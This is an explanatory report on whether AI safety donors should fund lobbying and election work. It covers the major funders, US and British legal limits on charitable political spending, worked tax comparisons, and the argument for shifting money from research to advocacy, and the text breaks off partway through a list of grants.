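# Whether AI safety philanthropists should fund political advocacy and lobbying

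## Who pays for AI safety, and what political advocacy means

AI safety is work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, up to catastrophe. Much of the money for it outside the AI companies comes from a small number of wealthy donors, most of whom made their fortunes in technology. These donors disagree about politics. Political advocacy means any organised effort to change what governments do, including public campaigns, lobbying and spending on elections. Some donors think it is the most useful thing they could fund. Others have mostly funded research and training, or would fund only certain kinds of political work.

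A donor with a million dollars can give it to researchers, who will spend it on salaries and computing time to test safeguards on AI models. The donor could instead give it to a policy institute that drafts rules for AI companies, give it to lobbyists who ask members of Congress to vote for those rules, or spend it on television advertisements for a candidate who supports them. This discussion focuses mainly on the United States, where most of the money and debate are.

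### The funders

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple also invested early in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Coefficient has given more than $8 billion since 2014. Its chief executive, Berger (2026), reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it gave over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. By September 2026 it was on track to give $2 billion that year, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

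These totals also cover global health, farm animal welfare and other causes, so they greatly overstate the money for AI. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) is a better guide to the size of the field. It puts philanthropic spending on climate change at roughly $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about twenty times philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety from all donors.

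The AI grants that Coefficient presents as its successes went to research, data, training and policy analysis. It funded Cybench, a test of how well AI models can hack computer systems; Epoch AI, which publishes data on trends in computing and models; and training programmes for new researchers. It also funded think tanks, including RAND and the Center for a New American Security, to study how to enforce rules through AI chips and how to protect the files that hold a trained model. None of these grants went to a lobbying or election group, but Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Coefficient has long funded the AI safety groups behind much of the current advocacy.

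Good Ventures also declines some political work that Coefficient's staff consider promising. In 2025 they gave the example of certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Coefficient brings such opportunities to other donors, more than twenty of whom it advises on AI. It argues that the source of money matters more in policy than in, say, buying mosquito nets, because a policy group's backers affect its influence. A right-of-centre group gains from right-of-centre funders, and a group working on European policy gains from European ones.

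Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund appoints outside evaluators, who each specify how much good every further dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn then specifies how far he wants to defer to each evaluator, and software turns these judgements into proposed grants, which he can adjust. The fund distributed $2 million in its round at the end of 2019 and about $42 million across two rounds in 2023, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2025 total was $34.9 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, which is less than the $36 million that Coefficient granted to the research group Redwood Research in November 2025. For 2026 the fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, a range that now includes separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human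 enhancement.

Tallinn has paid for political work more openly than Good Ventures has. His 2025 round included recommended grants of $1.6 million to the AI Policy Institute, which polls the public about AI and presses for regulation, $772,000 to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying group, and $516,000 to Encode, which campaigns for AI laws. These grants total about $2.9 million, less than a tenth of the round. Most of the rest went to research, and RAND's technology and security centre received about $1 million.

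The Future of Life Institute has a smaller annual budget and a more public style. It spent $17 million in 2024, about half of it on grants to other organisations and 11 per cent on media and outreach. Its independence rests on one gift from 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, donated a large quantity of Shiba Inu tokens, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. TodayOnChain's *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group* reports that he expected the institute to raise $10 million to $25 million from them because the market was thin, but it raised roughly $500 million. Buterin has since objected to the institute's move from technical work towards cultural and political action, and worries about what coordinated political action on that scale could do.

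Little of that fortune remains on the institute's own balance sheet. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 financial statement* records $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations in 2022, and its *2025 Audited Financial Statements* (2026) show total assets of $5.7 million at the end of 2025. The institute raised little from outside donors in 2025 and covered the shortfall with funds it treats as an endowment.

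Longview Philanthropy works independently of Coefficient. It advises donors and runs pooled funds, which combine several people's money and distribute it under one set of decisions. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund does much the same. Coefficient's staff have credited that fund with backing technical safety work when they themselves were slow to expand.

Individuals also give, many of them employees of AI companies and research groups. Curi reported in October 2026 that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races in the 2026 election cycle. The donors included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher at OpenAI, and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, began giving after he saw a super PAC backed by the AI industry raise large sums. (A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise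 and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) Eliosoff feared that politicians would stop talking about AI if they expected a rich opponent to target them, and he has given to members of both parties.

AI companies also give, though their money is corporate, not philanthropic. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates AI safeguards. That is more than Tallinn's whole 2025 round.

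### From research to elections

Political work ranges from studying policy to helping choose the people who make it. At the research end, institutes work out what a law might require and what it would cost. One example is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which compiles data on AI investment and semiconductors for policymakers. Its staff can influence a law without asking anyone to vote for it.

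The next activity is briefing officials, in which staff meet legislators, regulators and their aides to explain a problem or answer questions. CivAI, for example, builds demonstrations of what current AI systems can do, so that an official can watch a system produce a convincing fake or a scam message instead of reading about it. Briefing starts to become lobbying when staff ask for support on a particular bill.

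Public campaigns address voters at large. The Future of Life Institute runs one called Protect What's Human, and the institute also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. The other endorsers range from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers to the Congress of Christian Leaders and the protest group Pause AI. Such a campaign may change the political mood without naming any bill.

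Lobbying, in the narrow sense used here, means trying to influence specific legislation, either directly, by contacting lawmakers, or through the grassroots, by urging the public to contact them. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, has a separate organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, that does this work. The two are separate because US law limits how much a charity may lobby, while a 501(c)(4), or social welfare nonprofit, may lobby without limit.

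Election spending, at the far end of political advocacy, is money used to help or defeat candidates. Guardrails Alliance, a group with backing from technology workers, had raised $11.7 million across its super PAC and 501(c)(4) by October 2026. Its executive director, Shaunna Thomas, wants candidates who take AI industry money and oppose regulation to lose, and everyone to understand why.

The categories matter because donors often support one and refuse to support a closely related one. They also overlap in practice. Within a year, the same person may write a paper, brief a committee about it and lobby for the resulting bill, with a different legal entity paying each time.

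### When the political money arrived

The dates below cover money on both sides of the AI argument, along with one cycle of cryptocurrency spending that AI donors later cited.

- May 2022: Protect Our Future, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried largely financed, spends more than $10 million to support Carrick Flynn, a researcher on AI and pandemic policy, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Oregon.
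- November 2022: Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, goes bankrupt and his giving ends.
- 2024: Fairshake, a super PAC with cryptocurrency industry money, and its affiliates spend more than $130 million on congressional elections.
- August 2025: Leading the Future, a super PAC opposed to much AI regulation, launches with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, recount.
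- October 2025: Open Philanthropy, a month before its change of name, publicly asks other donors to enter the field.
- During 2026: Anthropic gives $40 million to Public First Action.
- October 2026: Spending by safety groups and individual donors on the cycle's races reaches $48 million. Leading the Future reports no new donations for the third quarter, and Brockman has withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million.
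- 3 November 2026: The midterm elections take place. Two days later the Future of Life Institute's head of US policy, Kleinman (2026), in *The pro-human movement is winning*, responds to the Senate results.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading.

### Money from company shares

The last of those dates may be the most important for donors. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, and much of the stock is already promised to charity. Canelakes describes three channels for these donations.

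Anthropic has put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion of their stock, and the company matches each share pledged with up to three more. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The fund, employee pledges and company match were together worth about $144 billion at the 23 November share price, excluding the founders' pledges.

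OpenAI has a comparable pool. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the nonprofit foundation that controls the company holds a 26 per cent stake worth about $130 billion. In May 2026, before Anthropic's listing, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the two companies' share sales would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, annual giving would rise by around $40 billion, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. One per cent of that increase would be $400 million a year, more than eight times what safety donors had spent on the 2026 races by October.

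Much of the new money cannot go into politics, however. Anthropic has said it will not use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Stock that employees donate to charity falls under US rules that bar charities from taking part in election campaigns. Employees can still spend the money they keep from selling shares on politics as they like, and the company can make its own political gifts, like the one to Public First Action.

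Timing and intent are also uncertain. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have given away most of their wealth. It is also unclear how much would go to AI safety. Berger said that he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient would become, since Anthropic's donors will each decide for themselves.

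Existing funders are already acting on the expectation of more money. Reid (2026) explains in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Good Ventures is speeding up its giving, partly because grantees need time to hire and plan before they can absorb larger sums. The commitment he announced is for global health, but political groups also need time to absorb larger sums. In remarks published by Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre at Stanford University, Tuna said that she and Moskovitz were nearing the rate at which they will spend down their fortune, which leaves Coefficient's staff freer to serve other donors.

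AI safety donors get conflicting advice about funding political work. Some advocates want to move money from research into lobbying, campaigns and elections, because they think safety research will change little unless governments require companies to use it. Others urge caution because the field may not yet know which laws to ask for, and visible political spending can make enemies. A third group would fund only some kinds of political work, but its members disagree about which.

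## What US law allows foundations, charities and individual donors to fund

Nearly anyone in the United States may pay for political advocacy, but a donor who takes a tax deduction for the money gives up some or all of the right to spend it on lobbying and elections. What a donor can fund depends on the kind of organisation or account that holds the money. Public charities and private foundations are both 501(c)(3) organisations. A public charity draws on many supporters, while one family or company usually funds a private foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, known as the sponsor. The donor takes the deduction when paying money in and recommends grants later. Donors can also give to a 501(c)(4), a super PAC or a candidate's campaign.

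| Vehicle | What it may fund | Is the gift deductible? | Does the public learn who gave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Research, education and grants to charities that lobby, but no lobbying of its own | Yes | Yes, for major donors |
| Public charity | Research, education and a limited amount of lobbying | Yes | Usually not |
| Donor-advised fund | In practice, grants to public charities | Yes, when the money goes in | No |
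| 501(c)(4) | Unlimited lobbying and some election spending | No | Usually not |
| Super PAC | Unlimited election spending without coordination with candidates | No | Yes |
| Gift to a candidate | The candidate's campaign, up to a legal limit | No | Yes, above a small threshold |

No 501(c)(3) organisation may take part in election campaigns, as staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation (2022) told senators. The lobbying rules are looser but more complicated.

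### What counts as lobbying

Tax law defines both direct and grassroots lobbying narrowly. A communication counts only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a position on it, according to *Investing in Change in Texas* (2022), a guide from Alliance for Justice, which trains nonprofits in advocacy law. To count as grassroots lobbying, it must also include a call to action, such as asking people to contact a legislator, printing a legislator's phone number or naming a legislator who is undecided on the bill.

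Under these definitions, a television advertisement warning that AI companies are moving too fast is not lobbying. An advertisement that attacks a named bill but doesn't ask viewers to do anything usually isn't either, though the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) has a special rule for some mass media advertisements. Asking the public to vote for a ballot measure is direct lobbying, because the voters act as the legislature.

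Agencies also fall outside the federal definition. Alliance for Justice points out that a private foundation could argue for or against an agency's proposed rule without breaking the tax code's ban on lobbying. Foundations can therefore try to influence a good deal of AI policy. For example, the US government sets export controls on AI chips largely through agency rules, so a foundation may press for stricter ones.

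### How much a charity may lobby

By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of a public charity's activities, a test that the law firm Venable calls vague in *Lobbying* (2026). The default test also defines lobbying more broadly, to include any activity that argues for passing or rejecting legislation. A charity that loses its tax exemption for lobbying too much owes a tax of 5 per cent of that year's lobbying spending, according to the IRS. Managers who agreed to the spending, knowing that the charity would probably lose its exemption as a result, can also owe 5 per cent.

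A charity can replace this test with a fixed dollar limit by filing a short form, known as the 501(h) election. The limit depends on how much the charity spends on its charitable purposes, and IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the scale:

- 20 per cent of the first $500,000
- 15 per cent of the next $500,000
- 10 per cent of the next $500,000
- 5 per cent of everything above $1.5 million, until the total reaches $1 million

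A charity that spends $10 million a year may spend $100,000, $75,000 and $50,000 on lobbying under the first three bands, plus 5 per cent of the remaining $8.5 million, or $425,000, for a total of $650,000. It may spend the whole amount on direct lobbying, such as meetings with legislators, but no more than a quarter of it, $162,500, on grassroots lobbying, such as advertisements asking voters to call their legislators.

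If the $10 million charity spent $750,000 on lobbying, it would exceed its $650,000 limit by $100,000 and owe a 25 per cent tax on the excess, or $25,000. It could also lose its tax exemption if it lobbied excessively over a four-year period. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which has no such limit, spent about $310,000 on lobbying in 2025.

The allowance stops growing once a charity spends $17 million a year, about the size of the Future of Life Institute. A charity spending $100 million may use only 1 per cent of its budget for lobbying, compared with 6.5 per cent for one spending $10 million. Growing charities that want to lobby therefore have a strong reason to set up a 501(c)(4). *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?* (Flannery and Mittendorf, 2025) cites research finding that about 2 per cent of 501(c)(3) organisations have elected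 to use the fixed limit. Many of the others probably do no lobbying.

### What a private foundation may pay for

Private foundations have no lobbying allowance. When a foundation spends money on lobbying, the IRS charges the foundation 20 per cent of the amount and charges any manager who knowingly agreed without good reason 5 per cent, up to $10,000. If the foundation doesn't correct the spending in time, it owes a further 100 per cent. A foundation that paid $100,000 for advertisements urging viewers to call their senators about an AI bill would owe $20,000, and another $100,000 if it didn't correct the spending in time.

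Foundations can still fund a lot of work that relates to legislation. The main Treasury regulation, *Propaganda influencing legislation* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012), exempts "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". Such a study may support a pending bill if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. The organisation has to make the study available to people on more than one side of the question, and the study may not directly urge readers to act on the bill.

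The regulation illustrates this with pesticides. A fair study of a harmful pesticide may call a pending Senate ban "appropriate and much needed" and name the undecided senators on the committee, but it loses the exemption if it also asks readers to write to those senators. A foundation also loses the exemption if it sponsors two television programmes and airs the one favouring a ban on a Thursday evening and the one opposing it at 7 a.m. on a Sunday.

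Whether research counts as lobbying can depend on when it is published. If an organisation writes a report mainly for a lobbying campaign and mails it to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact legislators, the cost of the research counts as lobbying along with the postage. If it first distributes the report to universities and newspapers, as it would an ordinary study, only the copying and mailing costs count. An AI policy institute with foundation money therefore has good reason to distribute its analysis this way before anyone uses it in a lobbying campaign.

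Foundations may also give technical advice to a legislative committee that asks for it in writing, and may include opinions if the committee asks for them. The request has to come from the committee as a body, so a letter or phone call from one senator's office doesn't qualify. Foundations need no exemption to explain to a senator how AI models work, because that involves no position on a bill.

The most flexible way for a foundation to support lobbying is a general support grant to a public charity. The charity may spend the grant on anything within its own legal limits, and the foundation owes no tax even if all of it goes to lobbying. The foundation may know in advance that the charity lobbies, but it may not earmark the money, meaning agree in writing or orally that the charity will use it for lobbying. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity with a budget of more than $7 million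 tells a foundation that it expects to lobby, and the foundation gives it $200,000 without owing tax.

Alliance for Justice complains in *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change* that many foundations' grant agreements forbid public charities to spend the money on lobbying, although no federal tax rule requires this restriction.

### A $500,000 project

Foundations that prefer to fund a particular project have to look at its budget. Suppose a public charity wants $500,000 for a year's work on testing AI models before release. It plans to spend $300,000 on a study, $100,000 on publishing the study and presenting it to officials of both parties, and $100,000 on asking legislators to vote for a testing bill.

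A private foundation may give up to $400,000, the part of the budget that is not for lobbying. It may rely on the charity's figures unless it has reason to doubt them. If it gave the full $500,000, $100,000 would be a taxable expenditure, and the foundation would owe the initial 20 per cent tax on that amount. The foundation would also owe tax if it gave only $150,000 but told the charity to spend $20,000 of that on a lobbyist.

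The ceiling applies to each foundation separately. Two foundations could give $250,000 each and together cover the whole project, including the lobbying, as long as neither earmarked its money for lobbying. The charity would still have to count the $100,000 against its own lobbying limit.

A foundation that funds a project in installments must consider how the charity spent the earlier ones. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity budgets half of a $100,000-a-year project for lobbying but spends $90,000 on lobbying in the first year. The foundation owes no tax on its first $40,000 payment. After learning how much went to lobbying, it pays another $40,000, and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying. The foundation owes tax on $30,000 of the second payment because it should have doubted the budget.

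### Foundation grants to a 501(c)(4)

A private foundation may give money to a 501(c)(4) only for charitable work such as research or public education, not for general support. The foundation must also take on "expenditure responsibility", which the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* describes. This means it investigates the recipient beforehand, signs a written agreement, collects reports on how the recipient spends the money, and reports the grant to the IRS. The recipient must agree not to use any of the grant for lobbying, influencing an election or running a voter registration drive.

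If a foundation misses one step, the grant becomes taxable. In one case, the IRS found that a foundation had not met the requirements because it left a grant off its annual return and corrected the mistake after the deadline. The paperwork is a burden for a small foundation, but the ban on lobbying matters more to AI safety groups, since they usually set up a 501(c)(4) to lobby.

Public charities that make grants, such as community foundations, have more freedom. They may earmark grants for lobbying, including to a 501(c)(4), as long as the amount fits within their own lobbying limit. If the recipient is also a public charity, that amount counts against both organisations' limits.

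### Why money in donor-advised funds is hard to move to advocacy

Once a donor has paid money into a donor-advised fund, the fund's sponsor legally controls it. The sponsor almost always follows the donor's recommendations, but only for the kinds of grant it allows. Fidelity Charitable, one of the large national sponsors, tells donors they may not use their accounts for lobbying or political contributions. Its *Grant review and due diligence process* also limits grants to 501(c)(3) public charities, which excludes every 501(c)(4), super PAC and campaign.

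Sponsors of donor-advised funds have some legal reason for caution. Under section 4966 of the tax code, a sponsor owes tax on any grant for a purpose that is not charitable, and on any grant to a non-charity for which it has not taken expenditure responsibility. The Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule* gives the rates as 20 per cent for the sponsor and 5 per cent for managers who knowingly agree to the grant. It is unclear how this tax applies to lobbying, so the United Philanthropy Forum (2024) asked the government to confirm that payments for lobbying are not taxable. The Treasury proposed detailed regulations in November 2023 but had not finalised them by May 2026.

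Money in donor-advised funds can still reach charities that lobby, through ordinary grants. Flannery and Mittendorf examined tax returns that US public charities filed electronically for 2020 to 2022. They counted a charity as politically engaged if it spent more than 1 per cent of its budget on lobbying, reported campaign activity of its own, or had an affiliate that worked on elections. Sponsors of donor-advised funds gave to these charities at nearly 1.7 times the rate of other donors. The study doesn't establish that the grants themselves paid for lobbying, but it suggests that the practical barrier for an AI safety donor is whether the recipient is a 501(c)(3) charity, rather than whether it does research or advocacy.

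Donor-advised funds also give donors privacy. A private foundation must publish the names of its major donors and of the groups it funds, but the sponsor of a donor-advised fund publishes only one combined list of grants from all its accounts. Flannery and Mittendorf found that sponsors that received more of their money from private foundations also gave more to politically engaged charities. They suggest that some foundation donors are using the accounts to avoid disclosure.

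### 501(c)(4)s, super PACs and candidates

Besides lobbying, a 501(c)(4) may do some election work, as long as that is not its main activity. It generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly, although election rules can require it to name those who pay for certain communications.

Donors can impose tighter limits than the law does. Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) to which Anthropic gave $40 million, has ties to three super PACs that back candidates who support AI safeguards. Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic said its donations were only for the group's policy work and could not go towards electing any particular candidate. Transformer, a news site whose main donor is Coefficient Giving, concluded in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* that this condition severely restricts how the group can answer better-funded opponents.

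Super PACs must disclose their donors. Gifts to federal candidates are also public, and in the 2025–26 cycle an individual could give each candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election. Foreign nationals without permanent residency, including AI researchers working in the United States on temporary visas, cannot legally give to candidates or super PACs.

Campaigns call direct gifts to candidates "hard money". Unlike super PAC money, it is controlled by the candidate. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, received such gifts from employees of Anthropic, Coefficient Giving and Redwood Research, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Those employers could not legally have given charitable money to his campaign.

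### What the choice costs an individual donor

Individuals can give to any of these vehicles, but giving to charities costs them less because those gifts are tax-deductible, while gifts to lobbying organisations and political campaigns are not. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026) reports that, beginning in 2026, donors who itemise can deduct only the part of their giving above 0.5 per cent of their income, and the deduction saves top-rate taxpayers at most 35 cents on the dollar, down from 37.

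A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to an AI safety charity cannot deduct the first $25,000, because it falls below the 0.5 per cent floor. Deducting the remaining $975,000 saves 35 per cent in federal tax, or $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. The donor could instead give that $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) or a super PAC. On tax grounds alone, a dollar of advocacy therefore has to do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar of charitable work to be the better gift. State income tax can raise that figure.

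The floor can eliminate the deduction for smaller donors. An engineer who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 in a year gets no federal deduction, because 0.5 per cent of $3 million is $15,000. Giving that money to a charity therefore costs the engineer the same as giving it to a 501(c)(4).

Many AI safety donors hold shares that have risen a great deal, so capital gains tax affects how their options compare. A donor who gives long-held shares to a public charity deducts their full market value and pays no capital gains tax on them. A donor who gives shares to a 501(c)(4) gets no deduction but generally also avoids capital gains tax, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Donations of Appreciated Stock to Social Welfare and Political Organizations* (2016). A donor who gives shares to a super PAC owes capital gains tax as if they had sold them.

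Suppose the same donor has $1 million of shares, bought for almost nothing, and would pay 23.8 per cent federal tax on selling them, leaving $762,000. Giving the shares to a charity instead saves $341,250 through the deduction, so the gift costs the donor $420,750. The table compares what each recipient would get for the same personal cost.

| Recipient | Cash gift costing the donor $658,750 | Share gift costing the donor $420,750 |
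|---|---|---|
| Public charity | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 501(c)(4) | $658,750 | about $552,000 |
| Super PAC | $658,750 | $420,750 |

If a donor gives shares, advocacy through a 501(c)(4) has to be about 1.8 times as valuable per dollar as the charity's work for the gift to do as much good, and a super PAC's work about 2.4 times. An employer's matching scheme that covers only charities would raise both figures. A donor who has chosen a 501(c)(4) still does better to give the shares than to sell them first, since the group receives $1 million instead of $762,000. Arnold & Porter advises the group to sell the shares in a year when it does no election spending, because otherwise it may owe corporate tax on some of the gain.

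The tax deduction gives well-paid employees the strongest reason to choose charities over 501(c)(4)s, but it matters much less to the largest donors because the law caps it as a share of income. Gifts of long-held shares to a public charity are deductible up to 30 per cent of income each year, and the donor can carry any excess forward for up to five years. A donor with an income of $5 million a year who gave $50 million of shares could deduct at most $1.5 million in each of six years, or $9 million altogether. The other $41 million would save no income tax, so giving it to a 501(c)(4) would cost no more. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are also free of gift tax.

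### British charity law

The rules in England and Wales depend more on a charity's purpose than on how much it spends. A charity may not exist to change the law. In *McGovern v Attorney General*, the High Court refused charitable status to a trust set up by Amnesty International because some of its aims were political. A charity may, however, campaign for a change in the law that would advance its charitable purpose, and the regulator, the Charity Commission, sets no percentage limit. Campaigning may not become the charity's only continuing activity, and the charity may not support a party or candidate. Separate election rules require groups to register if they spend above set amounts on campaigning that could influence voters. An AI safety charity there could spend half its budget in one year on lobbying for a bill, which would be very risky for an American charity.

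### How much of the caution comes from the law

Coefficient Giving has access to most of these vehicles. *Our Structure* lists the entities that award the grants Coefficient recommends, including Coefficient Giving Advisors, a public charity; the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a 501(c)(4); the Good Ventures Foundation; and donor-advised funds. Most of the staff who recommend grants work for a limited liability company that makes no grants itself. The Good Ventures Foundation cannot pay a 501(c)(4) to lobby, but the Action Fund can. In August 2024, Coefficient gave $3 million in general support to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4).

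Other rich donors can make similar arrangements. The family behind the Heising-Simons Foundation set up the Heising-Simons Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), to support work that the foundation often cannot (Alliance for Justice, 2022).

The law fully explains why foundations and charities stay out of elections, and why a foundation does not hire lobbyists. It largely explains why money in donor-advised funds stays with charities. It does not explain why a funder would withhold general support from a charity that lobbies or avoid campaigns aimed at government agencies, or why a donor with billions outside any foundation would not fund a 501(c)(4). Coefficient says it leaves some policy groups to other donors because a group's backers affect its influence, which is a political judgement rather than a legal one.

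Most large AI safety funders, then, are cautious about funding political work mainly by choice. But a donor who puts shares into a foundation or donor-advised fund cannot later take them back and spend them on an election. Anthropic's founders and employees will have to decide whether to give shares this way when they can move their stock in 2027.

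## The case for moving money from research to advocacy

Some people who work on AI policy think the large funders' caution is a serious mistake. Jason Green-Lowe made the most detailed case in 2025, in seven essays called *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He was then running the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws and was short of money, so he had a stake in whether donors funded advocacy. In 2026 a writer on the blog The Counterfactual reached a similar conclusion by comparing what donors give to research with what they give to politics.

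### Why policy ideas need advocates

Green-Lowe argues that technical safety research needs less promotion than AI governance, which is work on the rules and incentives that AI companies face. A researcher who finds a cheap way to make models more reliable doesn't have to do much to promote it. Engineers at AI companies already want reliable models, and the researcher wants the credit. But a rule that makes companies test their models before release takes time and money to follow, so some of them will pay lobbyists to stop it.

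A policy can fail even without opposition if nobody in Congress has time to understand it. Green-Lowe imagines an aide who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for each. If one area is technology, with 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours. If 25 groups are proposing something on AI, each proposal gets one hour a year, and he thinks interruptions cut that to 20 or 30 minutes. An aide who has never studied computer science is unlikely to work out why mandatory security audits for AI companies might matter in that time.

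His own meetings gave him some evidence for this. In December 2024 he told congressional offices that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers, and at least five of them, including some on the Judiciary Committee, hadn't known this. In April 2025 the director of a lawmaker's district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. These are one lobbyist's anecdotes, but they concern basic facts that another research paper would not teach to people who don't read research papers.

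Green-Lowe models the value of governance work as roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of the field's ideas and P is the power of its advocacy, so better ideas add almost no value if P is close to zero.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe used the websites and LinkedIn pages of organisations working on AI governance in the United States to estimate how much of their staff time goes to research and how much to advocacy. He sorted staff by job title and split managers' time between the two. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

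He left out technical researchers, government employees, the 22 staff of the data group Epoch AI and the ten people at his own organisation. Adding his own staff to the advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He also allowed for researchers who sometimes brief officials. If each spent a tenth of their time on this, and did it half as well as a professional, there would still be nearly three researchers for every advocate. He did not publish his list of names because some organisations prefer to keep a low profile, so others can't easily check how he classified people.

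He thinks the ratio should be reversed, and uses a building site to explain why. A crew of 1,000 builders gains a lot from one full-time surveyor because better plans help all of them, but a crew of two would be foolish to make one of them a surveyor. In his view, governance research helps only through the people who take it to officials, and there are too few of them to justify so much research.

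Green-Lowe also ranks work by how many steps it is from changing companies' incentives. Passing a law changes them directly. Persuading legislators is one step away, drafting a bill is two, commenting on someone else's draft is three, and general papers about AI risk are four or more. He puts a 2025 RAND paper on whether AI could cause human extinction in the last group, because it mostly recommends further research. He would assign perhaps 10 or 20 per cent of the field to drafting and move as many academic researchers as possible into advocacy.

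He wants the change made quickly. He accepts that a new field needs some abstract research, but thinks AI governance has largely done it. He also expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to arrive by about the mid-2030s, and to kill most people if companies' incentives stay the same. On that timetable, a paper that shapes a law in 2040 comes too late. Someone who expects slower progress or a smaller danger loses less by waiting for better policy ideas.

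The building-site comparison has two weaknesses. First, research can reach government without this field's advocates. For example, an official who writes export rules for AI chips can use a study of chip smuggling directly. Second, we know that another builder will put up more houses, but the staff count gives no evidence that another advocate will win any votes.

### Whether safety research works without laws

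The writer on The Counterfactual doubts that technical research can do much by itself. Most of it matters only if the companies building the most advanced models use it, and no law requires them to. One company may adopt a safeguard voluntarily while its competitors reject it because they think it would slow them down.

Green-Lowe seems to disagree, since he thinks good technical ideas spread without much help. Both may be right, but about different techniques. Companies have commercial reasons to adopt a method that makes a model follow instructions better, but much less reason to adopt months of extra testing or a safeguard that makes a model slower and more expensive to run. Research on such measures therefore depends much more on legislation, and a donor could reasonably pay for advocacy to support it while still funding research on methods that companies have commercial reasons to adopt.

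The writer also thinks research cannot absorb the money coming from AI company shares. Only a few thousand people work on AI risk, and about 30 to 60 people in the field decide on grants. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave out $140 million in 2025 with three investigators. Advertising, film and election campaigns are established industries that could take billions at once.

One reason to fund advocacy is that most Americans favour AI regulation but don't think about it much when they vote. In the Yale Youth Poll of spring 2026, 24 per cent of voters rated AI as important, compared with 84 per cent for the cost of living and 75 per cent for healthcare. One proposal is to pay for films, national advertisements and coalitions of people who already have complaints about AI, including parents, workers and privacy campaigners.

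The field's largest media project so far reflects poorly on this plan. *The AI Doc*, a documentary with an Oscar-winning director and good reviews, earned $713,480 in American cinemas, or 64,000 tickets by the writer's estimate. The writer blames the cinema release and points to *The Social Dilemma*, a film about social media that reached 100 million households through Netflix. That explanation may be right, but it rests on a comparison of two films.

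### What Coefficient Giving funded in 2025

In an earlier essay, the same writer tried to measure how much donors favour research. Coefficient gave nearly $40 million to MATS, a fellowship for safety researchers, and $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people to enter the field. With the Redwood Research grant, the three organisations received about $100 million.

The writer then looked through Coefficient's public database, found 158 AI grants for 2025 and counted only three for policy work. They went to RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Training for Good, which runs a policy fellowship. This count was too low, because the writer had found the grants by searching for the word "policy". A reader pointed out at least five more of over $1 million each:

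- the Oxford AI governance initiative
- Global Shield, for advocacy on global catastrophic risks
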